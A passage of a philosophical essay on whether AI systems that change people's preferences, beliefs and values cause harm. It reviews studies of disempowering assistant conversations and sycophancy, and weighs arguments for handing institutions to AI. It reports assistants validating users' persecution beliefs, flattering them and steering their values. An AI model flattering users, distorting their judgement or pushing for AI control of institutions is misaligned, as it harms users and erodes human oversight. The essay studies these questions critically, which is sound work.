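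These limits protect Bob from a large change without anyone having to decide which of his selves is right. But they restrict only the size and speed of a change, not its direction. They would also stop the AI from converting Diana to exercise in one step, and they would still let it manipulate both of them a little. *Constructive Alignment* treats large or rapid changes that leave people worse off as the most concerning, but to apply that idea to Bob we again have to know whose judgement to use, because by influenced Bob's standards he is better off than before.

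The result also depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education, a fair baseline might be a human tutor. For Bob, it could be a website that makes no recommendations, or the one he used before, which may already have shown him plenty of conspiracy theories. If the old website is the baseline, an assistant could use none of its budget and still influence him as much as that website did.

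Bob could choose the baseline and the limits himself when he first starts using the assistant. That would respect his higher-order preferences, and it resembles the document the nobleman signed. But if he could never revise his choices, they would still bind him after he had good reasons to change his mind. If he could revise them whenever he liked, an assistant that scored better with looser limits would be rewarded for persuading him to loosen them.

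## What has been observed among users of AI assistants

Researchers can study real users as well as invented ones like Carroll and colleagues' Bob and Alice. In December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The figure in October 2025 was about 800 million. An influence that changed one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users would now change more than a million people.

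How people's preferences change is what matters on a preference view. A woman who talks to an assistant about her marriage may come to believe that her husband is lying to her. Her belief has changed, but if it is false, her idealised preferences may be the same as before. She may instead come to care less about loyalty and more about her own comfort, which is a changed preference. Or she may keep her beliefs and values but get into the habit of letting the assistant decide what she should do, which could serve her preferences well or badly, depending on what it decides.

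### What the Claude.ai study looked for

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. When the paper appeared, two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

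One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave his beliefs unchanged but pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest he cares about. Or, short of time, he might ask it to write a public comment for him, and the comment might not express his view.

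The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person in many situations. Their definition compares a judgement with the values a person already has, so it covers an assistant that overrides the man's love of forests, but does not clearly cover one that removes it. Once he no longer cares about forests, his support for clearing this one fits his values. The researchers say that people must discover their values for themselves, but their definition includes no way to distinguish a discovery from a replacement.

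A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small Claude model first removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion from "none" to "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

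The ratings for value judgements depend largely on how much the user relies on Claude to make them. If a user asks whether to leave a partner who doesn't share her hobbies, and Claude asks what matters to her in the relationship, the conversation is rated as having no potential for distortion. A single answer that firmly tells a student to obey his parents and study engineering instead of art is enough for a moderate rating. A conversation in which a user asks more than forty times whether she is a good person is rated severe. This part of the study therefore measures how much users delegate moral judgement to Claude, which might change their values but doesn't show that they have changed.

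The researchers compared 350 of the larger model's ratings, from 50 conversations, with a person's ratings of the same conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The study therefore gives only a rough estimate of how common these conversations are.

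### How common these conversations were

The table combines rates from the paper and a summary by Anthropic. The last column gives the share of all conversations that contained signs of actual distortion.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
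| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, the most common topic.

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Some users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. Others sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases are evidence of changed beliefs and of delegation that went wrong.

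The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement, but they warn that such cases may still have occurred. Their method could detect distortion only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. The method is especially poor at finding changed values, because a person whose values have changed will probably judge the conversation by her new ones and see nothing to regret.

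Anthropic stresses that users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted its answers. By Ammann's test, this counts in favour of any resulting change, because the users chose to seek guidance. But someone who asks for advice about one quarrel has not chosen to become unable to handle quarrels without it, and may not foresee that.

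To look for a trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. It also increased within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise.

The increase began around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. They may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, so personal ones made up more of the sample.

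### Why users' approval doesn't settle the matter

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. They gave these ratings after the conversation could already have influenced them, so a thumbs-up can mean either that Claude met the standards a person started with or that it changed those standards in its own favour. We can't tell which from the rating alone. If Claude convinces a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, for example, he may be grateful to it for exposing the plot, much as Bob came to approve of his own conversion.

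Users rated conversations worse than average when there were signs that their actions had actually been distorted, and better than average when there were signs that their beliefs had been. The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The difference in ratings therefore may not mean that people notice when they have acted against their values but not when they have been misled. The paper also reports low ratings where value judgements seemed to have been distorted, but that result is less reliable because the researchers had found no clear example with which to check their method of detecting such cases.

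An experiment on flattery shows that one conversation with an AI can affect both a person's judgement and her approval of the AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how flattering AI replies affected people's views of conflicts with others. On the study's rating scales, flattery made people feel 1.08 points more in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies' quality 0.38 points higher and their own likelihood of using the AI again 0.51 points higher. The standard errors were between 0.09 and 0.14, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

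This experiment mainly changed how people judged a particular conflict, which is closer to a belief than to a lasting preference. But the flattery that made people more sure of themselves also made them think better of the AI, so a developer who saw only their ratings would conclude that the AI had served them well.

A defender of a preference view could reply that some people like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a genuine and lasting wish to defer, in which case Claude is giving these people what they want. But some users also have a higher-order preference against their own behaviour. In one group of conversations, people treated Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but carried on. They resemble a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't, and a thumbs-up rating measures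 only the first of these preferences.

Users' approval also matters because developers use human feedback to train assistants, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The model's scores did not favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but using them did little to reduce disempowerment.

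### Experiments on beliefs and attitudes

Unlike transcripts, experiments can show what users would have thought without the assistant, because researchers decide at random who uses the AI and compare the groups afterwards.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a study in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Some of the results pages included an AI-generated summary. People who saw a summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

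Support for a policy is a preference, but it often depends on beliefs about what the policy will do. Some of the summaries emphasised health harms and others health benefits, so readers may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as good health, and changed their minds only about how to get it. Someone who holds a preference view can handle that case by checking whether the summary was accurate.

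Help with writing can change opinions too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write about whether social media is good for society when an assistant suggests ways to finish their sentences that all support one side. It cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants affected both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence to save time has delegated part of her writing and may not have changed her mind, but if her answers to later questions have changed as well, the assistant has affected what she thinks.

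### Experiments on values and preferences

Fewer studies measure values directly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a standard questionnaire to measure which values mattered most to 200 adults in the United States. The participants considered real dilemmas in which personal and social values conflicted. Those who discussed a dilemma with an AI model then gave more priority to personal values than a control group who only read AI-generated points. The shift appeared in all three groups that talked to an AI, but it was temporary.

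By Elster's reversibility test, a shift that soon disappears looks more like an effect of the person's circumstances than something she has learned. That is only partly reassuring, because someone who talks to an assistant every day might keep returning to those circumstances. The study doesn't show whether repeated shifts would add up or whether people would get used to the conversations.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in Hong Kong in which short conversations with a chatbot changed the moral judgements of 54 young adults. The change was still present 14 to 16 days later, when 47 of them took part in a follow-up. The sample was small. Although the title refers to moral values, the study measured judgements about right and wrong, and did not test whether people wanted different things or acted differently in their own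 lives.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closest to measuring a changed preference, because it examines whom people choose to confide in. After sharing their feelings with an AI, participants were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This happened even when they had not chosen the AI, although the support was better only for those who had chosen it. So people can come to prefer something without having had a better experience of it. In two of the experiments, however, participants made their next choice immediately afterwards, while the conversation was still fresh.

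Flattery from AI may also make other people less appealing. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 adults in the United States to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. About 84 percent of those assigned an AI completed all 12 sessions. The researchers concluded that flattering AI gradually made contact with people feel harder and less rewarding.

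If someone then turns to the AI more often, her preference has adapted, but in the opposite way to that of the fox, who lost interest in grapes he couldn't reach. She can still see her friends, but she may value them less because the AI requires so little of her. On a preference view, we can't simply say that she is missing something, since she may now get more of what she wants. We would have to ask whether she also wanted to remain a person who enjoys her friends' company.

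### The habit of delegating

People can also come to rely on AI without changing what they believe or value. The longest follow-up among these experiments is *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which reports on participants a year after a five-week experiment in which researchers assigned them to use AI for social and emotional purposes. It examines what predicted problematic AI use, and also covers dependence and loneliness. The findings help identify who is at risk, but the study measured a pattern of behaviour rather than what people value.

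Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which sustained AI use had no discernible long-term benefit for psychological or social well-being. In one of them, people readily followed the AI's personal advice. The lack of benefit weakens the case for delegating decisions to AI as a way to be happier, but it doesn't count against delegating just to make fewer decisions.

The studies described here examined people who asked for help or read what an AI had written, but newer products can act before anyone asks. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run continuously, check a user's email and calendar for changes she may have missed, and can browse websites and make purchases for her. The user must still confirm every payment, but as agents take over more small decisions, she may have fewer chances to notice that she would have chosen differently.

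### People who grew up before AI assistants

None of these experiments seems to have tested whether using an assistant weakens people's wish to decide for themselves. The questionnaire in *Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closest, because the personal values it covers include independence in thought and action. But they also include pleasure, achievement and power, so a general shift towards personal values doesn't show whether people cared more or less about independence.

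The studies came even less close to measuring whether people want humans to direct their own institutions. How much people use AI in their personal lives may not predict whether they would accept being governed by it. For example, a man who lets Claude write his messages may be determined to keep humans in charge of the courts. The research on political regimes in East Germany and China measured political attitudes more directly, but humans ran the institutions it examined.

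Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers must rely either on analyses that AI companies choose to publish or on public collections of conversations, which may not represent how most people use AI. In spring 2026, it ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Such data could show how people use Claude, but researchers would need a different sort of study to follow the same users for years and ask what they want.

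Most of the experiments lasted from a single session to about a month, and all followed individuals. Their adult participants had formed most of their tastes and loyalties before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the results cannot show how a generation raised with AI assistants will differ from its parents. A child who was three then will turn eighteen in about 2037. Researchers could ask teenagers now whether they would still want to make their own decisions even if an assistant would make better ones, and ask the same question of people who turn eighteen in later years.

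## A generation that no longer wants humans to direct their own future

Suppose researchers do ask each new generation whether it wants to make its own decisions, and fewer people say yes each time. By 2130, AI systems run most institutions and nobody minds. Whether this is a loss depends on which rule is used to count preferences, and a small calculation shows how much the results differ.

### One set of numbers

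Each generation in this example has 100 people. Members of the earlier generation want humans to keep directing their own future, with a strength of 4. In later generations, people who grow up under human-run institutions want human direction with a strength of 3, and those who grow up under AI-run institutions want AI direction with a strength of 5. A satisfied preference scores its strength and a frustrated one scores 0. Nobody has measured these strengths, so the figures only illustrate how the rules work.

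| Whose preferences count | Human direction | AI direction |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier generation only | 400 | 0 |
| One later generation only | 300 | 500 |
| The earlier generation and one later one | 700 | 500 |
| The earlier generation and ten later ones | 3,400 | 5,000 |

Only human direction satisfies the earlier generation, so it starts with a total of 100 × 4 = 400. Each later generation gets what it wants on either path, adding 300 under human direction and 500 under AI direction, so AI direction gains 200 on human direction with every generation. The totals are equal at 1,000 after two later generations, and AI direction is ahead from the third onwards.

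The concurrence requirement excludes the earlier generation's 400, because those people are dead by the time the later institutions exist. AI direction then wins from the start. Counting the earlier wish again for each generation it concerns would instead favor human direction, by 7,000 to 5,000 over ten generations. But, as in the forest example, this would give a single wish almost unlimited weight.

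If only frustrated preferences count, as Fehige thinks, human direction is better. It frustrates nobody, whereas AI direction frustrates preferences worth 400, no matter how many contented generations follow. This result depends entirely on counting the wishes of people who have died. With the concurrence requirement added, neither path frustrates any preferences, so the rule ranks them equally.

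The long-run totals depend on the difference in preference strength, which is 3 for human direction and 5 for AI direction. If both strengths were 4, human direction would stay 400 ahead for ever. The totals are the same whether people want AI direction more strongly because it serves them better or because AI-run schools are good at making children enthusiastic about it.

### Why both paths win approval

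People who grow up under either kind of institution will be glad their ancestors chose it. As with the forests and the plastic trees, a planner therefore cannot use that approval to decide between the two kinds of institution.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally, in an essay on control over future values, that almost anyone who comes into existence with certain values is glad that the process behind them did not produce someone with different values. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered, but their approval would not reassure us.

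Letting approval with a strength of 5 beat approval with a strength of 3 would favour institutions that are better at producing enthusiasm for themselves, and an operator of Zinke's machine could produce any amount of enthusiasm.

Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the *earlier* people would be glad on reflection. His example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. If Aristotle would have accepted the case against slavery once he understood it, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Similarly, we could ask whether the earlier 100 would still object to AI direction if they fully understood their descendants' lives. This test can distinguish the two paths because the earlier people's preferences existed before anyone chose a path. But it gives priority to one generation's judgement, which the great-grandchildren have no obvious reason to accept.

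### Accepting that descendants will differ

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI research, thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of change. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If these assumptions are right, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI.

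The table assumes that human-run institutions will go on producing people who want human direction. Suppose instead that, from the sixth later generation onwards, people raised under those institutions want AI direction, with a strength of 3. Keeping humans in charge for ten later generations would then no longer give everyone what they want. It would satisfy preferences worth 400 + 5 × 300 = 1,900 and frustrate preferences worth 5 × 300 = 1,500.

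Hanson also gives a reason not to let the earlier generation decide. He thinks that if people in the past had understood the changes ahead of them, most would probably have voted against most of those changes. Where change has been good, he partly credits people's ignorance of what was coming. A rule that counted only the earlier generation's preferences would have let each generation in history stop the next from changing, which is a severe form of lock-in.

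But we judge those past changes good by values that the changes gave us, and Carlsmith warns against relying on that kind of approval. Carlsmith also finds a tension in Hanson's use of history. Hanson seems to think that the ancient Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection, but that we should still control our descendants no more than the Greeks controlled us. If so, we should expect our descendants' values to horrify us on reflection too. Carlsmith asks why we should welcome that, since anyone who expects the future to be worthless by her own considered standards has a reason to influence it.

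Hanson also argues that AI systems will be our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that humans have long passed on their behaviour more through culture than through DNA, and that we are now building AI systems that express and value things like friendship, law, democracy and liberty. He expects these systems to pass the same traits on to the systems they build. He compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed.

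If the earlier generation would count AI systems as its descendants, AI direction might satisfy its wish, depending on exactly what it wants. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson puts a similar question to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A person who likes a particular song might not mind losing it as long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop as long as people still had music, or something like music. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Someone who holds a preference view can give the same answer about self-direction. If people want *human beings* to decide, decisions by minds that inherit human culture will not satisfy them, even if natural selection does not distinguish between the two.

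Some of Hanson's critics reply that AI could change values much faster than culture does. Hanson answers in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that cultural change should be fast too, and he doubts that speed by the clock matters in itself. On a preference view, speed matters when the change is fast compared with a human life. If the change takes fifty years, many people will see humans stop directing their own future while they still want humans to direct it, and the frustration of that preference counts even under the concurrence requirement.

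According to Lantz, Hanson also said that trying to control what our descendants value seemed neither feasible nor fair, and asked why they shouldn't choose what to become, as we do. This appeal to fairness relies on something besides preference satisfaction. It also fits the central case poorly if the great-grandchildren have little say in what comes after them. Hanson's position avoids locking in our preferences, but it would not stop AI-run institutions from locking in the preferences they produce.

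### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a much stronger case for AI direction. It argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided the AIs think carefully about morality and revise their values when they find good reasons to. Its reasons are that such AIs could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and quick enough to manage very rapid technological change. Before any handover, it argues, the AIs should show that they have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, and have made lower-stakes decisions well.

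Bentham's Bulldog argues that those who fear an alien future face a dilemma, because values either stay roughly the same over very long periods or drift. Keeping them the same would require lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society. If they drift, the future will seem alien whoever is in charge, so we might as well have careful reflection guide the change.

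The dilemma is less troubling for people who want human self-direction, because they need not want values to stay the same. They can want humans to keep arguing and deciding even if they expect their descendants to change their minds about almost everything. They would see handing control to AIs as a loss in itself, even if the AIs' values never became fixed.

The essay compares giving humans a veto over wiser AIs to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works for chess because the beginner and Carlsen both want to win. It works less well when people disagree about what to aim for, or when they want humans to decide even if the decisions are worse. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only as a means to good decisions, but on a preference view this does not hold for people who want humans to be in charge for its own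 sake.

Bentham's Bulldog openly goes beyond a preference view, arguing that if there are objective moral facts, preferences that conflict with them "ought to be revised". In that case, neither the earlier generation's 400 nor the later generations' 500 would settle the question. If there are no such facts, Bentham's Bulldog argues, the AIs should follow a compromise between the moral views that people would reach on reflection. For example, if half of humanity would accept one theory, 30 percent a second and 20 percent a third, the AIs should decide as a parliament with those shares of seats would. This second proposal is close to a preference view that counts idealised preferences.

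The essay also claims that most future beings with interests may be digital, and that keeping power in human hands would exclude them. A preference view gives no reason to ignore these beings' preferences just because they are digital. Suppose each later generation included 1,000 AI systems that each wanted, with a strength of 1, to take part in governing. Keeping power in human hands would then frustrate preferences with a total strength of 1,000 in each generation. By the reasoning about Arneson's pill, these preferences give us little reason to build such systems, but they would have to count once the systems existed.

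Under one compromise in the essay, humans would keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. This might satisfy most people who want humans to direct their own future, since they presumably care more about courts and schools than about distant galaxies. If so, the compromise avoids the central case, because the great-grandchildren would still govern themselves.

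### Objecting to how the preferences were formed

Other critics would ask how the great-grandchildren came to want AI direction. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that Lewis's claim that those who choose later people's values are tyrants fails to distinguish creating people with certain values from changing the values of people who already exist. In one example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create a woman who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates a man who loves joy and beauty does nothing to the woman, because she never exists. But breaking into a living woman's house and altering her brain while she slept would override what she already wanted.

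Carlsmith also denies that the man is a slave. Somebody chose his values and could predict what he would do with them, but he still thinks and chooses for himself, and nobody threatens or confines him. On this view, earlier people's influence on what the great-grandchildren want does not by itself make them unfree.

A gradual transition involves both kinds of influence. If a forty-year-old judge wants humans to run the courts and AI-run media slowly persuade her not to care, she is more like the sleeping woman. Her great-granddaughter is more like the man, so Carlsmith's proposed norms for influencing existing people protect the judge better than they protect her. He asks whether people consent, understand what they are getting into, and are free to refuse. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by directly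 editing his brain.

These norms are harder to apply to young children, whom Carlsmith describes as partly like clay. He still thinks that creating people with chosen values can be tyrannical. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Every copy would approve, so the objection can't rest on the copies' preferences. On a preference view, it could rest on the preferences of other people who do not want such a future, but enough contented copies would outweigh them, just as Nora's objection to using the machine on her daughter could be outweighed.

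Suppose we refuse to count preferences that arose illegitimately. If AI-run schools hide the history of human government, the later generations' 500s no longer count, and human direction wins by 3,400 to 0 over ten generations. But human-run schools also teach children what to value. If they glorify human government just as dishonestly, the later 300s no longer count either, leaving 400 to 0. If both kinds of school are honest, the totals return to 3,400 and 5,000. This test settles the question only when one path uses worse methods than the other. It may not settle this case, because the great-grandchildren may have had an excellent education.

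Like Arneson's wants after the pill, the great-grandchildren's wants would still matter in deciding how to treat them, even if we objected to how an institution had formed those wants.

Restricting the methods used to change people's values carries little risk of lock-in, because people can still change their minds in legitimate ways. Carlsmith does not think we must avoid influencing later values altogether, since leaving them to chance and natural selection is not obviously better. But he thinks our civilisation should become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term direction.

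### What people would want on reflection

One response to disagreement between generations is to ask what people would want if they understood more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, developed an influential version of this idea for advanced AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI to act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", rather than on a list of our stated wishes (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). A later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI act only to the extent that most existing humans would predictably want the same things.

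That version starts from the humans who exist when the AI makes its prediction. If the AI predicts now, it will extrapolate from people like the earlier 100, but if it waits until 2130, it will extrapolate from the great-grandchildren. The two groups could know all the same facts and still want different things, so the answer may depend on the date.

Even starting with the earlier generation's preferences might not favour human direction. On reflection, those people might find that they only wanted their descendants to live under whichever institutions the descendants preferred. Either path would then satisfy them. With one later generation, the totals would be 700 for human direction and 900 for AI direction. If half of the 100 reached this view and the other half still wanted humans to decide, they might agree too little for the AI to act.

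Another of Hanson's conversations, with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and paraphrased by Lantz, shows how hard such predictions are. Mowshowitz thinks most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replies that many would be upset by how we treat our elders and family lineages, and by our failure to worship their gods. He adds that arguments rarely change people's values, which tend to follow changes in the world around them.

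In his original wording, Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". In the central case, this doesn't specify which institutions we would have grown up under. The AI could model people growing up together under human-run institutions or AI-run ones. They may come to value whichever kind of direction they grew up with, so whoever specifies the upbringing may be choosing the result.

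Carlsmith argues that even extrapolation leaves later values to the arbitrary preferences of the present generation. A fully democratic process would still include far fewer people than it affected, as if 100 people were deciding for the 1,000 who would live over the next ten generations. Including the later people would be fairer, but what they want, and even who they are, depends on the decision.

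Extrapolated volition is still a preference view as long as outcomes are good because they satisfy the idealised preferences. Its risk of lock-in depends on how people use it. An AI that extrapolated once and acted on the result for ever would lock in what one generation would have wanted on reflection. This is better than locking in what that generation wants now, but it could still leave later people unable to revise the answer. Repeating the process would avoid that, though each repetition would start from people whom the previous answer had helped to shape.

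### Protecting agency separately

AI safety researchers often aim for systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that this is not enough, because AI systems can change what people intend. An AI might also take away people's control while preserving their feeling of being in control. The great-grandchildren could approve of every decision because they wanted less than people used to.

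The researchers define agency, roughly, as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. They propose that an AI should maximise the sum of two terms, one for how well an action matches what people want and another for its effects on everyone's agency. To measure one person's agency, *F*, they add up the values of the goals available to her:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

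Here *f*(*g*) reflects how much a goal would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Because a gain in one goal could hide a loss in another, the researchers give a separate weight, ζ, to any goal whose value falls. Suppose an action raises one goal's value from 5 to 9 and lowers another's from 5 to 2. The plain sum rises from 10 to 11, but with ζ = 0.25 the new score is 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5. This is below the original 10, so the action counts as a loss.

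However, the weight has no effect when a goal disappears completely, because it multiplies whatever value the goal has left. If the first goal rose to 11 and the second fell to 0, the score would be 11 whatever ζ was, and the action would count as an improvement. A stronger safeguard would have to penalise the size of the loss.

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person chose repeatedly among four options with equal long-run rewards. When only random influences affected how she valued the options, her choices stayed fairly evenly spread over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it thought she valued most and slightly increased that option's value to her. One option eventually dominated, even though the AI's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences. Limiting how far the AI could change her values largely preserved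 the other options. Because the researchers built this feedback into the model, the simulations show how choices could narrow but don't measure how often real assistants cause this.

The result in the central case could change if human direction were given a bonus of *A* for each later generation because it protects people's agency. Over ten generations, human direction would then score 400 + 10(300 + *A*), which exceeds 5,000 if *A* is more than 160. A bonus of at least 200 would keep it ahead however many generations followed.

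The table already includes what the great-grandchildren want, so the bonus rests on a judgement that agency is good for them whether or not they care about it. This means the proposal is no longer a pure preference view. The definition confirms this, since it counts only goals that promote well-being.

It is also unclear how much agency they would lose. They could have many careers, friendships and hobbies to choose from while having no say in government. Mitelut and colleagues want humans to keep control of social and political goals as well, and suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to take part in government, as a practical guide. Someone still has to decide how much losing that right matters compared with having more choice in the rest of life.

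The researchers consider the objection that giving up some capacities for safety may be a natural bargain, like the one single cells made when they became parts of larger organisms. They ask who would have the authority to accept this bargain for everyone. That is a fair challenge to a generation that permanently hands over its descendants' power. But a rule that no benefit could justify a loss of agency would also bind people who wanted to accept the bargain after careful thought. It would lock in the importance that earlier people gave to agency, though not their particular tastes.

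### Keeping the choice open

Someone who holds a preference view can have a different reason to protect agency, since nobody knows what later people will want. Suppose the first generation to grow up under AI-run institutions is equally likely to want AI direction or human direction, in either case with a strength of 5. If the handover is permanent, it satisfies preferences worth 250 on average, less than the 300 expected from human direction. If that generation can switch back, it will get what it wants in either case, satisfying preferences worth 500.

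Reversibility might also satisfy the earlier generation, if it only wanted humans to keep the final say. Letting AI direct the future, with people able to end the arrangement, would then score 400 + 10 × 500 = 5,400 over ten contented generations, more than either path in the table, and would frustrate nobody. It would not satisfy the earlier generation if they wanted humans to *make* the decisions, not just to be able to take them back.

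Bentham's Bulldog proposes a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, for humans to take back control. People would also need to know how to run courts and ministries, have information that AI-run institutions did not control, and be able to enforce the result. Even then, a vote every twenty years might never change anything. In the example with certain preferences, each generation raised under AI-run institutions would vote 100 to 0 to keep them, without ever having tried anything else.

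A society directed by AI could keep some towns under human government and let people live in them for several years, so that they could compare the two from experience. A society run by humans could likewise let some towns try AI direction. Bentham's Bulldog argues that starting with humans in charge isn't obviously safer, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for long periods. That is a good reason to keep both kinds of town. Still, handing power to AI later would probably be easier than taking it back, because people who have never governed may have to learn how from the systems they want to replace.

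Such towns could also create frustration. Suppose living in a human-run town leads 20 people in each generation of 100 to want human direction, with a strength of 5. If they have to return to AI-run institutions, the total strength of satisfied preferences falls from 500 to 400, and a planner who looked only at that total might want to close the towns. Letting people stay would satisfy those who only want to govern their own communities, but not those who want humanity as a whole to direct its future.

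A rule that keeps the choice between human and AI direction open also constrains later people, who might want to settle it permanently. On a preference view, frustrating that wish counts against the rule, but the preferences of the generations after them may justify it. The rule fixes much less than a permanent choice would, and people could still live under either arrangement for as long as they liked.

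Suppose some people move from AI-run institutions to a human-run town and come to prefer human direction there. By Elster's standard, their judgement would deserve extra weight because they had tried both ways of life, provided they still preferred human direction after several years back under AI-run institutions.
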